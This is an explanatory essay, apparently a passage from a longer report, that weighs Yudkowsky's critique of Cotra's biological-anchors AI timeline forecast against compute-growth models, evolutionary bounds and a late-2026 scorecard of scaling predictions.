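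A new paradigm might also need more compute than the old one. This happened to Moravec, who didn't foresee the enormous amount of compute that training would need. Alexander thought this was a strong reply to Yudkowsky. Earlier forecasters had mostly expected AI too soon, and Yudkowsky cited their failures as a warning to Cotra, but he argued that she was probably wrong in the opposite direction because knowledge accumulates, so the resources needed to build something rarely increase. This argument is persuasive about required compute, which can only fall as people learn, but less so about a forecaster's estimate of it, which may have been too low from the start.

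It is also unclear what would count as a new paradigm. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that no change on the scale Yudkowsky predicted had happened yet. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* cites test-time compute as exactly such a change, because it altered what developers gained from additional computation. This disagreement makes the prediction of a new paradigm hard to test.

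### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky also insinuates that the model was adjusted to produce a conventional date. The writer Charles Platt had observed that people always expect strong AI thirty years from the time they are speaking, and Cotra's median of 2052 was 32 years away when she made the forecast. When OpenPhil mentions its estimate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky's character says he had been wondering which adjustable figure had produced a result so close to thirty years.

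Yudkowsky traces the law through Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and mathematician who predicted superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" in a 1993 speech. Yudkowsky suspects the number was a joke, because Vinge cited Platt in the same speech. He prefers Vinge's other statement, that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Several readers looked for better evidence. Matthew Barnett drew Platt's law across a graph of published predictions of when AI would arrive, collected by the research group AI Impacts. He thought the law fitted well enough for one that was half a joke. Karnofsky disagreed, so Barnett calculated a line of best fit, which didn't match the law very well. A few extreme predictions can strongly affect such a line. When Barnett removed every date after 2100, a cut he described as very arbitrary, the match improved and the median prediction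 was 25 years away.

The forecasts in this dispute only loosely fit the thirty-year pattern. Alexander says Moravec and Kurzweil each gave a date 22 years away, but in 1988 Moravec actually put human-level AI about 40 years away, and in 2001 Kurzweil put it 28 years away. Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast was 21 years ahead. Forecasters do seem to prefer dates a few decades away, but not thirty years in particular.

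Platt's law also implies that the forecast date should recede as time passes, but Cotra's moved closer. By 2022 her median was about 2040, 18 years away. Karnofsky, who used the same report, had a median about 40 years away, and he knew people who had read it and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

Shimi thought all this was beside the point. He argued that Yudkowsky could delete Platt's law without changing any of his real arguments, and noted that OpenPhil rebukes him for the remark about thirty years, which suggests that Yudkowsky knew it was unfair. Kokotajlo took the law more seriously. He argued that if Cotra's model had enough adjustable parts to produce almost any date, its date might reflect something other than evidence. A long record of people predicting thirty years would support that suspicion, and the suspicion would be weaker if they usually predicted ten or sixty.

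Kokotajlo is right that the law could be evidence of bias. But a biased person may still calculate correctly, and the only way to find out is to check the calculation. A forecast of "a few decades" can also be right. Karnofsky pointed out that if transformative AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, people who predicted in the 1990s or 2000s that it was a few decades away will have done rather well.

### A limit instead of a date

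Karnofsky mainly objected that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the report didn't make. In his view, Cotra had described one very expensive way to build transformative AI and estimated when somebody could afford it, without trying to predict how people would actually build it. Her estimate therefore gave a date by which transformative AI should have arrived. A new paradigm before 2050 would make AI arrive sooner, but the estimate would still be useful.

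Cotra's text supports much of this reading. She wrote that people might use the route she described or any other that needed less computing power, so for that reason her probabilities should be too low. She expected them to be too high for dates only a few years away, when developers might have enough compute but lack the data or the testing. She expected them to be too low for the 2070s, since by then somebody would probably have found a completely different route. She judged that these errors ran in opposite directions and used her probabilities as a rough central estimate.

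This last decision leaves Karnofsky's defence incomplete, because a central estimate isn't a limit. Most people who quoted 2052 presented it as a date, so Yudkowsky could reasonably attack it as a date.

Yudkowsky also denied that using far more compute was certain to work. He thought that simply enlarging the networks of 2021 would probably stop helping long before they reached human ability. Karnofsky agreed that the exact design of GPT-3 might fail, but thought that something fairly close to it would probably succeed, given decades of improvements and vastly more compute. They disagreed about how neural networks would behave at untested sizes, which neither could settle by studying brains.

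### What should people use instead?

Christiano wanted to know what the trick was supposed to be worse than. To say that a method never works, he argued, somebody should compare it with another method that people could have used at the time. As far as he could tell, forecasts that resembled biological anchors had done fairly well by that standard. He found Moravec's view quite sensible in hindsight, and more reasonable than Yudkowsky's own view ten years later. (He admitted that he had only skimmed the post.)

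Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought this asked too much. He had talked to several people with excellent forecasting records, who could recognise a bad method but found what they did too complicated to explain in full. A comment under *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* tells of a retired engineer who fixes a machine by making a chalk mark on one plate, then charges $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

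Christiano accepted that someone might have a better method without being able to describe it, but he objected to the word "never", which is a claim about the historical record. The engineer's customers could also see that their machine had started working again, whereas Yudkowsky had given his critics little to check. He refused to name a median year, partly because he thought putting his intuitions into numbers would make them worse, and said only that he behaved like someone who expected AGI well before 2050. Alexander did find that Yudkowsky had once given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

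Yudkowsky's practical advice was to plan for no more than two years' warning. He also rejected the idea that people who distrust their own forecasts should move towards Cotra's. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali argues that a later and more spread-out forecast is humbler, so anyone who might be wrong should expect AGI later. Yudkowsky asks him about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. That forecast is extremely spread out, but it isn't humble, because it implies about a 99% chance that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Yudkowsky adds that the real Open Philanthropy doesn't argue like Humbali.

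Humbali is clearly wrong, so there is no special reason to treat 2052 as the default. But people still have to make decisions. Kokotajlo gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to graduate school, who needs some idea of how likely AGI is before she finishes. Always being ready for AGI within two years would rule out most degrees.

People can make some decisions without a numerical forecast. One commenter described being asked in 2015 to estimate the market for carbon fibre in cars ten years later. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed more than a thousandfold, so he explained this in his report and drew a chart of what might happen and how to respond. His readers could wait for events and consult the chart, whereas the student has to decide now.

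Kokotajlo kept Cotra's framework but replaced the six anchors with his own probabilities for how much compute transformative AI would require, using the anchors as only part of his evidence. He then derived the dates from the trends in spending, prices and algorithms. He thought a forecaster could also include the chance of a new paradigm or a shortage of data. This approach drops the part of the model that Yudkowsky attacked most fiercely but keeps the idea of two lines that cross, which Yudkowsky uses himself.

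Shimi replied that Kokotajlo's forecast still has the original problem. Kokotajlo needs to know how much compute is enough, and Yudkowsky claimed that nobody does. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the same point more bluntly, calling the estimate of required compute the hard part. Without the anchors, the forecast rests openly on Kokotajlo's judgement. Anyone who distrusts that judgement can at least enter different probabilities and see how far the date moves.

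## Can both positions be held at once?

Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both expect AGI to become possible when the available compute, which is rising, reaches the required compute, which is falling. This is enough to check whether Yudkowsky can consistently claim that more computing power makes AGI easier to build and that nobody can predict when it will be built. The simple model below is this report's own, though Yudkowsky mentions all the quantities in it.

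### The slope and the height

The better builders understand intelligence, the less compute they need to build AGI. Suppose they would need 10^40 FLOP with a crude understanding, 10^35 with a moderate one, and 10^30 with a good one. If their understanding improves from crude to moderate, they need 100,000 times less compute. If they instead get 100,000 times more compute, going from 10^35 FLOP to 10^40, they can build AGI with a crude understanding where they used to need a moderate one. So "more compute means less understanding needed" and "more understanding means less compute needed" describe the same relationship.

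The two positions are logically compatible. AGI becomes possible when available compute is at least R(U). Yudkowsky claims that this boundary slopes downwards but denies that anyone knows how high it is. If all three figures above were a million times larger, the slope would be the same, but AGI would be much further away.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If somebody calculates that this now takes an IQ of 200, and the cleverest people have about 190, the law implies that somebody will be able to destroy the world in fifteen years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calls the figure of 200 "complete garbage", even if the law is exactly true. If the real figure is 180, somebody could destroy the world today, and if it is 230, nobody will be able to for sixty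 years.

He can also believe that the threshold is falling without knowing how fast, or whether the rate is constant. *open problems in the law of mad science* restates the joke as a fall of x points every y years and doubts that x and y are constant. The threshold presumably fell at different speeds in the time of Alhazen, who studied optics a thousand years ago, and that of Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. The post tentatively suggests that the speed depends mostly on economic growth.

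### How much an unknown height matters

The model is easier to turn into dates if we combine its two lines into one for effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms. AGI then becomes possible when effective compute reaches a fixed requirement, the amount of compute needed with 2020 algorithms.

This calculation assumes that the largest training run in 2020 used 10^23 FLOP, roughly what GPT-3 took. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it reaches R FLOP log(R/10^23) ÷ log(g) years after 2020. The table uses two annual growth rates from Astral Codex Ten: the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected and the 10.7-fold that Alexander says happened.

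| Compute required with 2020's algorithms (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2031 | 2026 |
| 10^35 | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

These requirements are illustrations, though two of them have appeared before. Kokotajlo thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and he reported that Cotra put the chance of that at about 50%. Cotra's evolution anchor was about 10^41 FLOP.

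The requirements span twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. This range changes the date by about 22 years at the slower growth rate and about 12 at the faster one. The uncertainty in years is the uncertainty in orders of magnitude divided by the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains each year, which is 0.56 at the slower rate and 1.03 at the faster one. A tenfold mistake about the requirement therefore moves the date by almost two years at the slower rate and just under one at the faster rate.

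The faster compute grows, the less it matters that nobody knows how much of it AGI requires. Yudkowsky could reply that twelve orders of magnitude is far too narrow a range for the requirement. If it could fall anywhere within thirty orders of magnitude, the dates would spread over 54 years at the slower growth rate and 29 at the faster one. But even a 29-year range tells us much more than knowing nothing about the date.

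Each year that developers fail to build AGI also rules out more low values for the compute it requires. At the faster rate, they have already passed 10^29 FLOP in 2020's terms, so if they still can't build AGI, the requirement must be higher than that. Their failure doesn't limit how high the requirement could be.

Constant growth is a simplification, and it is least plausible in the bottom row, because companies can't multiply their spending every year for three decades. In Cotra's model, once spending reaches its limit, effective compute takes about four years to grow tenfold. This is one reason her evolution anchor takes much longer to reach than the table suggests.

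Growth may also be uneven because some algorithms, like the transformer, help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm whose benefit equals a doubling of compute at 10^15 FLOP and a thousandfold increase at 10^25 FLOP. If that benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in physical compute, each such increase raises effective compute almost nineteenfold. A chip shortage would then slow the growth of effective compute more than the growth of physical compute.

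The rate of algorithmic progress is also unsettled. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's figures for catch-up progress range from 16-fold to 60-fold. One commenter on MIRI's analysis objected that most of the difference came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The lower estimates are probably more relevant to the table anyway, because catch-up progress requires an existing system to catch up with, and AGI doesn't exist yet.

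### Does evolution set a ceiling?

Yudkowsky's own extreme case, evolution, is a problem for his position. If evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, the total computation it used is enough for builders who understand nothing. Since R only falls as people learn, that total should also be enough for builders who understand more. Anyone who can estimate it therefore knows something about how high the boundary is.

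In the dialogue he comes close to accepting this. He says that in 1960 the way to get AGI quickly from an unlimited computer with the fewest operations might have been a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using 10^43 operations. Gradient descent searches more efficiently, and he thinks it has cut the total by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects further knowledge to bring the total closer to the amount of computation needed to run a single brain.

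But he calls these "two bad anchors" and offers them only to people who insist on using biology. To consider how far progress could go, he imagines a future textbook that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a computer could perform perhaps 10^15 or 10^16 operations in a year. A range from there to 10^43 gives some information about how much computation AI would need, but hardly enough to predict a date.

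In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examined how much we can infer from evolution about the difficulty of building AI. According to an announcement of the paper, *[LINK] How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman was then a research fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, so this scrutiny came partly from Yudkowsky's own side. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do so fairly soon.

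The paper estimates how much computing power it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total. Other animals bring this to perhaps 10^25. Simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron must be. The lower figure looks a little optimistic, since even the least demanding neuron model the paper mentions gives about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10^16, and Shulman and Bostrom thought that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap.

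Over a year, that range totals about 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is near the bottom of it, so it is less clearly a safe upper bound than its size suggests.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste by selecting for intelligence directly. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it often works against intelligence, because a large brain needs food and takes time to grow. Shulman and Bostrom thought that direct selection might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computing power, but they found no good basis for choosing between these figures.

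The engineer would also have to supply an environment, which counts against these savings. Animals evolved in real forests and oceans, which required no computation, but simulated animals need a simulated environment. Simulating it atom by atom would be infeasible. Robots in the real world wouldn't help, since they might take millions of years to repeat the important steps. Shulman and Bostrom expected that a simpler environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. If they are right, the environment may need only modest computation, but nobody has shown how simple it can be.

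The more fundamental problem is that evolution may have been lucky. A lottery winner who bought one ticket for £2 would be wrong to conclude that winning costs £2. Every species able to wonder how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that this happens on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. People would then have to simulate vast numbers of planets, and the computation done on Earth wouldn't be an upper limit on the computation needed.

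Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which there are more observers like them. This makes the theory that evolution succeeds easily 10^1000 times more credible than the theory that it succeeded on Earth by luck, and almost no evidence could outweigh that. Under a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as though they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so its success on Earth is no evidence that success is common, and people have to look for other evidence.

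Evolution produced clever animals more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. So it probably doesn't take extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a crow's intelligence. But this doesn't show how much luck it took for the worm to evolve, or how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's.

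The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence required a handful of very improbable steps rather than hundreds. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people trying to pick a series of locks within an hour. Among those who succeed, each of the really hard locks takes about the same time, and about as much time is left over at the end. Earth may have a little over a billion years of habitability left, out of about five and a half billion, which is roughly what a handful of hard steps would leave. In Hanson's calculation, if there were seven such steps, only 21% of planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did.

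Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection about luck loses all or some of its force, depending on which principle is right. But a successful lock-picker's times don't show how hard the hardest lock was, so even one improbable step could put the true upper limit far above Earth's total. Evolution therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the height of the boundary, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that "we know almost nothing" about it.

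In the comments under the dialogue, Adam Shimi thought Yudkowsky would accept evolution as an upper bound in principle but doubt that anyone could translate it into compute for human researchers. Kosoy said a bound based on biology would require people to find, fairly quickly, the best discoverable algorithm for whatever compute they had. It would also require that evolution had not discovered any algorithm that people can't. She couldn't see how this justified the neural network anchors, which get most of the weight in Cotra's forecast, because modern algorithms might stop improving too soon.

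### Too high, or no use at all?

The OpenPhil character in the dialogue makes a sharper complaint that Yudkowsky is inconsistent. The character suggests that its calculation gives at least a soft upper bound, meaning that the compute actually required probably doesn't exceed that figure. Yudkowsky won't accept this because he doubts that the networks described in the calculation would work at all. But he has already said that the estimate is predictably too high, since researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. The character replies that he has to pick one criticism or the other.

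This is right. Someone who says a plumber's quote is bound to be too high accepts that the job will probably cost less than the quote, so she can't also say the quote is no guide to the most she is likely to pay.

Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his opinion. He now says that the biological estimate alone would provide very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he believes OpenPhil's dates are too late, based on his own model of the world.

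The revised view is consistent. Yudkowsky can say that 2050 is too late without treating Cotra's calculation as evidence, just as someone who sees the sun directly overhead can say that a stopped clock showing six is ahead of the real time. But his reason for thinking the date too late has to come from his own beliefs about how much compute AGI requires, and he doesn't set them out in enough detail for anyone to check.

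His argument that knowledge accumulates isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster's estimate may have been far too low from the start. If she estimates 10^33 FLOP when the real requirement is 10^38, better methods could cut the requirement a thousandfold and her estimate would still be a hundred times too low.

OpenPhil similarly argues that, by the same reasoning, Moravec should have concluded in 1988 that engineers were bound to find a method that needed less computing power than biology's, and so expected AGI before 2010. Yudkowsky replies that he doesn't give this critique "zero weight". His view that the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know" fits his claim that nobody knew the height, but it fits less well with his confidence in 2021 that Cotra's dates were too late.

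### Does urgency need a date?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that "the air is filling up with AI smoke". If nobody knows how high the boundary is, it isn't obvious how he could tell that people were getting close to it. A downward slope means the danger grows every year, but it was presumably growing in Alhazen's time too, and Alhazen had no reason to prepare for AGI.

Yudkowsky's answer is to plan for no more than two years' warning, which may require only a very weak belief about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that being caught unprepared for AGI would be a thousand times worse than staying prepared for a year. Preparing is then worthwhile as long as the chance of AGI arriving that year is more than one in a thousand, so people can decide to prepare without choosing between 2030 and 2050.

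Still, the policy requires people to believe that the chance isn't much smaller than one in a thousand, which is a belief about the height. The evidence needed also depends on how expensive the preparations are. A researcher can keep an emergency plan on file for decades at almost no cost, but a government would want better evidence that the danger was near before closing its chip factories.

Yudkowsky accepts that people's plans, including his own, reveal what they think is likely, whether or not they give probabilities. He has moved his own expectations of when AGI will arrive slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed, but he says Cotra's report didn't change them at all. He objects to using brains to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, and thinks people are more likely to learn this by watching what AI systems can do. That evidence is legitimate,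 but an impression formed this way is harder for other people to check than a calculation.

The growth rates in the table show why Yudkowsky might be right about the warning time. Suppose people recognise that AGI is close once effective compute is within a factor of a hundred of the requirement. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, they have about three and a half years to act. If it grows 10.7-fold, they have just under two. The factor of a hundred is invented, and Yudkowsky based his two years on how badly people had timed earlier inventions. But faster growth leaves people less time to react once they see AGI coming, even though it makes a forecaster's dates more precise.

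Some preparations take longer than any plausible warning. If it takes ten years to learn how to make an AGI safe, a policy that assumes two years' warning requires starting that work now. The exact date of AGI's arrival then matters only if it is more than ten years away.

### When more compute buys nothing

The hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to defend is the Mad Science law's claim that the understanding builders need falls steadily. On Xu's account, each algorithm improves with compute only up to a point. Beyond that point, builders with ten times more compute need just as much understanding as before, because they still lack a better method.

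Yudkowsky's examples support this. He says people could have guessed early on that support vector machines would never produce AGI, because adding more compute to them did not keep improving their answers. Larger computers did little to reduce how much anyone relying on that method needed to understand.

A flat stretch also makes the dates unreliable. Suppose AGI requires 10^35 FLOP in 2020's terms, but the known methods stop improving at 10^32. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers reach 10^32 during 2028, and after that more compute doesn't help. In the table, AGI becomes possible in about 2032. If somebody finds a better method in 2035, AGI becomes possible immediately, because enough compute has been available for three years. If nobody finds one until 2060, the table is wrong by 28 years.

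Yudkowsky could defend only the weaker law that more computing power never increases the understanding people need to build AGI. This is surely true, since a faster computer can run everything a slower one could. He could add that a large enough computer would make up for any missing idea, as the total computation used by evolution suggests. But that computer may be so far out of reach that, in practice, more computing power won't reduce the understanding needed until somebody has the idea.

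New ideas can also increase how much understanding compute can replace. Yudkowsky says the latest paradigm uses far more compute than earlier ones, but saves programmers' labour and reduces what they need to know. He thinks simply adding layers to neural networks has already removed "a pretty large bite" of the knowledge that builders would have needed. But someone first had to discover how to train networks with many layers. The amount of understanding AGI requires may therefore fall in occasional large steps, each beginning with a discovery.

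Yudkowsky's institute seems to have expected something like this in 2010, when he and his colleagues wrote that they didn't know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem requiring new insight, rather than a hardware problem that would "fall to Moore's Law". That suspicion is also a claim about how much compute AI would need, since it implies that the methods of 2010 would have needed more than Moore's law was going to provide.

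## What did each side predict about scaling, and what happened?

Yudkowsky refused to name a year for AGI, but he and the forecasters made other predictions that people can check. Some were about the price of computers, for dates that have long passed. Others were about what would happen if developers made neural networks much larger, which they later did.

| Who and when | Prediction | What would count against it | Late 2026 |
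|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer performs 10^13 operations per second before 2010 | No such machine by 2010 | Right |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $1,000 computer does the same by 2030 | No such machine by 2030 | Right, about ten years early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Machines match people in about 2028 | No such machine for some years after 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | A $1,000 computer performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023 | No such machine in 2023 | Wrong |
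| Kurzweil, 2001 | Human-level AI arrives in 2029 | No such AI by the end of 2029 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Better hardware reduces the understanding that builders need | Builders with huge computers still get nowhere without a theory of intelligence | Largely right, with a catch |
| Cotra, 2020 | The compute needed for a given ability halves every two to three years | A clearly different measured rate | Wrong, much too slow |
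| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2052 | Arrival before about 2031, to which she gave 10% | Open, but looks late |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | The GPT design levels off at about what GPT-4 would do | A much larger network of the same design keeps improving | Not directly tested |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | The technique called mixture-of-experts probably goes nowhere | Leading developers adopt it | Wrong |
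| Yudkowsky, 2021 | A new paradigm replaces deep learning unless AGI comes early | AGI comes late, through deep learning | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | AGI arrives well before 2050 (his implied median) | No AGI by 2050 | Open |

### The price of a brain

Moravec's hardware forecasts have done best. Supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second several years before his deadline. The PlayStation 5, a games console released in 2020 for $499, is slightly faster than that, so his forecast for cheap computers was too cautious.

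Kurzweil's figure for 2023 was about 2,000 times higher, and nothing on sale for $1,000 that year came close. In a note to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky equates the figure with two of Google's "TPU v4 pods", each a cluster of thousands of AI chips. But in another note he puts ten pods at 10^19 operations per second, which would make Kurzweil's figure for the brain only a fiftieth of one pod. Even a fiftieth of a pod cost far more than $1,000. Kurzweil had expected the doublings to speed up, but by 2020 they had slowed.

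### The argument with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968, along with video conferencing and linked documents. Engelbart understood what computers could become better than almost anyone, and his team used its own tools to improve its tools, but it still lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

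He therefore doubted that an AI's architecture, or general design, would matter as much as its accumulated knowledge of particular fields. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered a great deal, and cited the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence.

The two sides argued about DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, had one neural network and learned only by playing against itself. The network suggested moves, the program looked ahead from them, and the network then learned from the results. In three days it was better than any human player. DeepMind used none of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. The finished program needed four of Google's AI chips to play, but its training games took far more.

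Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. He also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". In 2021 he said much the same about GPT-2 and GPT-3. He had argued to Hanson that one design could generalise at least to a certain degree without experts adjusting it for every field. His reaction when these systems appeared made him think he must have forgotten that this was only a lower limit.

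The admission is slightly flattering to Yudkowsky, since the mistake he admits is not having gone far enough in his own direction. That seems fair for AlphaGo Zero, although Go is a closed game in which a program can generate all its own experience. It is less clearly fair for GPT-3, which learned from a huge amount of human writing, the sort of accumulated knowledge that Hanson thought an AI would need. But Hanson was wrong about how an AI would get it. In the debate he praised Cyc, whose staff typed in facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky was right to think the project hopeless.

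Hanson's predictions about hardware were more accurate. In 2011 he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to use old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade fairly well. Two years later, Yudkowsky still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". During the debate, he had guessed that a mind as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but AI progress since then has come on vastly larger machines.

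This mistake is odd given Yudkowsky's Moore's Law of Mad Science, which implies that hardware lets people manage with less understanding. If so, one would expect people who don't understand intelligence to buy a great deal of hardware. The giant data centres fit that general claim better than they fit his forecast.

### Would a bigger GPT stop improving?

By 2021 Yudkowsky knew that neural networks had improved as they grew, but he doubted that this would continue for long. He mostly suspected that if somebody enlarged the exact GPT design to the size Cotra had calculated for a human brain, and trained it with 2021 methods, it would stop improving "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level" and behave roughly as GPT-4 would. GPT-4 didn't appear for another fifteen months, so he was also guessing what it would be like.

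GPT-3 had changed his view slightly. In a conversation that year, he called it some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who seemed to have made something like an advance prediction. But it didn't convince him that the same design would match a person at 3 × 10^14 parameters.

Nobody is known to have tried to build a network that large, with well over a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3. Developers have also changed their training methods as well as the size of their networks, which makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. The closest test of scale alone is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI made it mainly by using more compute for the same kind of training, reportedly about ten times as much as for GPT-4. It was better than GPT-4, but many users found it disappointing, and it was much worse at mathematics than o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained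 to reason at length before answering.

A modest improvement is roughly what somebody who believed in steady scaling should have expected from GPT-4.5, even though it sounds like levelling off. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times more compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, on their scale of ability if the algorithms stay the same. GPT-5 is about one unit above GPT-4 on that scale, so a tenfold increase covers about two-fifths of the distance between them. OpenAI would have needed nearly 400 times GPT-4's compute to cover the whole distance without better algorithms.

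GPT-5, which followed in August 2025, does not show the effect of size alone. OpenAI also used a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, and let the model compute for longer before it answered. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that these methods would bring very fast progress. He used a measure from the research group METR, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. On this measure, very fast progress might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks by that August.

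Progress did not slow in 2025. The length of task that models could manage doubled every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the whole record. Greenblatt put this at around 50% faster than the historical rate. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and done several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Even if size alone had stopped helping, developers found other uses for computing power quickly enough to maintain the overall trend.

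Yudkowsky's prediction was strictly about a network's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. The best test would therefore compare successive models before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published such figures in November 2026, using a version of the same measure called perplexity. A perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, describes the figures as showing how perplexity has improved over time. That is evidence against a complete halt in improvement. But any changes OpenAI made to its networks and training text would also have affected the figures, so they don't test the exact GPT design either.

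The latest systems are far beyond GPT-4. In the same newsletter, Zvi reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so people mainly need to confirm that it proves the right statement. OpenAI's newest system in early December was GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Zvi thought it was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using one of Anthropic's models.

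None of these systems has exactly the GPT design of 2021, so Yudkowsky's suspicion could still be true as he worded it, but it was a poor guide to how far similar methods would go. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT-3 would probably reach human ability, given decades of improvements and vastly more compute. Five years later, that guess looks better than it did at the time.

### Mixture-of-experts and the next paradigm

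In the dialogue, Yudkowsky used mixture-of-experts to illustrate how a forecast of required compute might become outdated. A mixture-of-experts network consists partly of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it can be very large without needing a correspondingly large amount of computation. Yudkowsky didn't expect the technique to succeed, and said he wouldn't have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising.

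Developers soon adopted it widely. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them at a time.

His wider argument held up better than his example. He said even a small change of this kind would make Cotra's calculations obsolete if it cut costs by more than half in two years. By the figures Alexander uses in Astral Codex Ten, better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed by about two-thirds every year, a ninefold reduction over two years. Mixture-of-experts presumably accounts for only part of that.

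The prediction about paradigms is harder to score. Yudkowsky was certain that people could find something more efficient than training enormous networks by gradient descent. He thought that if AGI came from gradient descent anyway, it would be because AGI had arrived too soon for anyone to develop the alternative. He guessed this would probably mean before 2040, but put three question marks after the year. An AGI built with a larger version of today's networks would therefore count clearly against him if it arrived in 2048, but not if it arrived in 2029.

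Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning was "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is now succeeding quickly. But Yudkowsky took little risk, because his prediction allowed for both keeping deep learning and abandoning it. It did exclude Cotra's central case, in which developers spend thirty years enlarging the same kind of network before it works. Few people now expect that. According to Alexander, those who still give very late dates mostly think the current paradigm will fail.

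Yudkowsky's implied median, "well before 2050", is even vaguer. In February 2026 Alexander described the discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and nearly all of that range fits Yudkowsky's description. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would show that Yudkowsky was right to expect it sooner than Cotra did, but not that he had known how much sooner.

### Has hardware let careless people build AI?

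Yudkowsky's older claim that builders can use hardware in place of understanding has held up well in one respect. Developers know a good deal about how to train a network, such as how much text to use for a network of a given size, but much less about how the trained network produces its answers. DeepMind did not have to teach AlphaGo Zero any strategy, and OpenAI did not have to write down English grammar for GPT-3.

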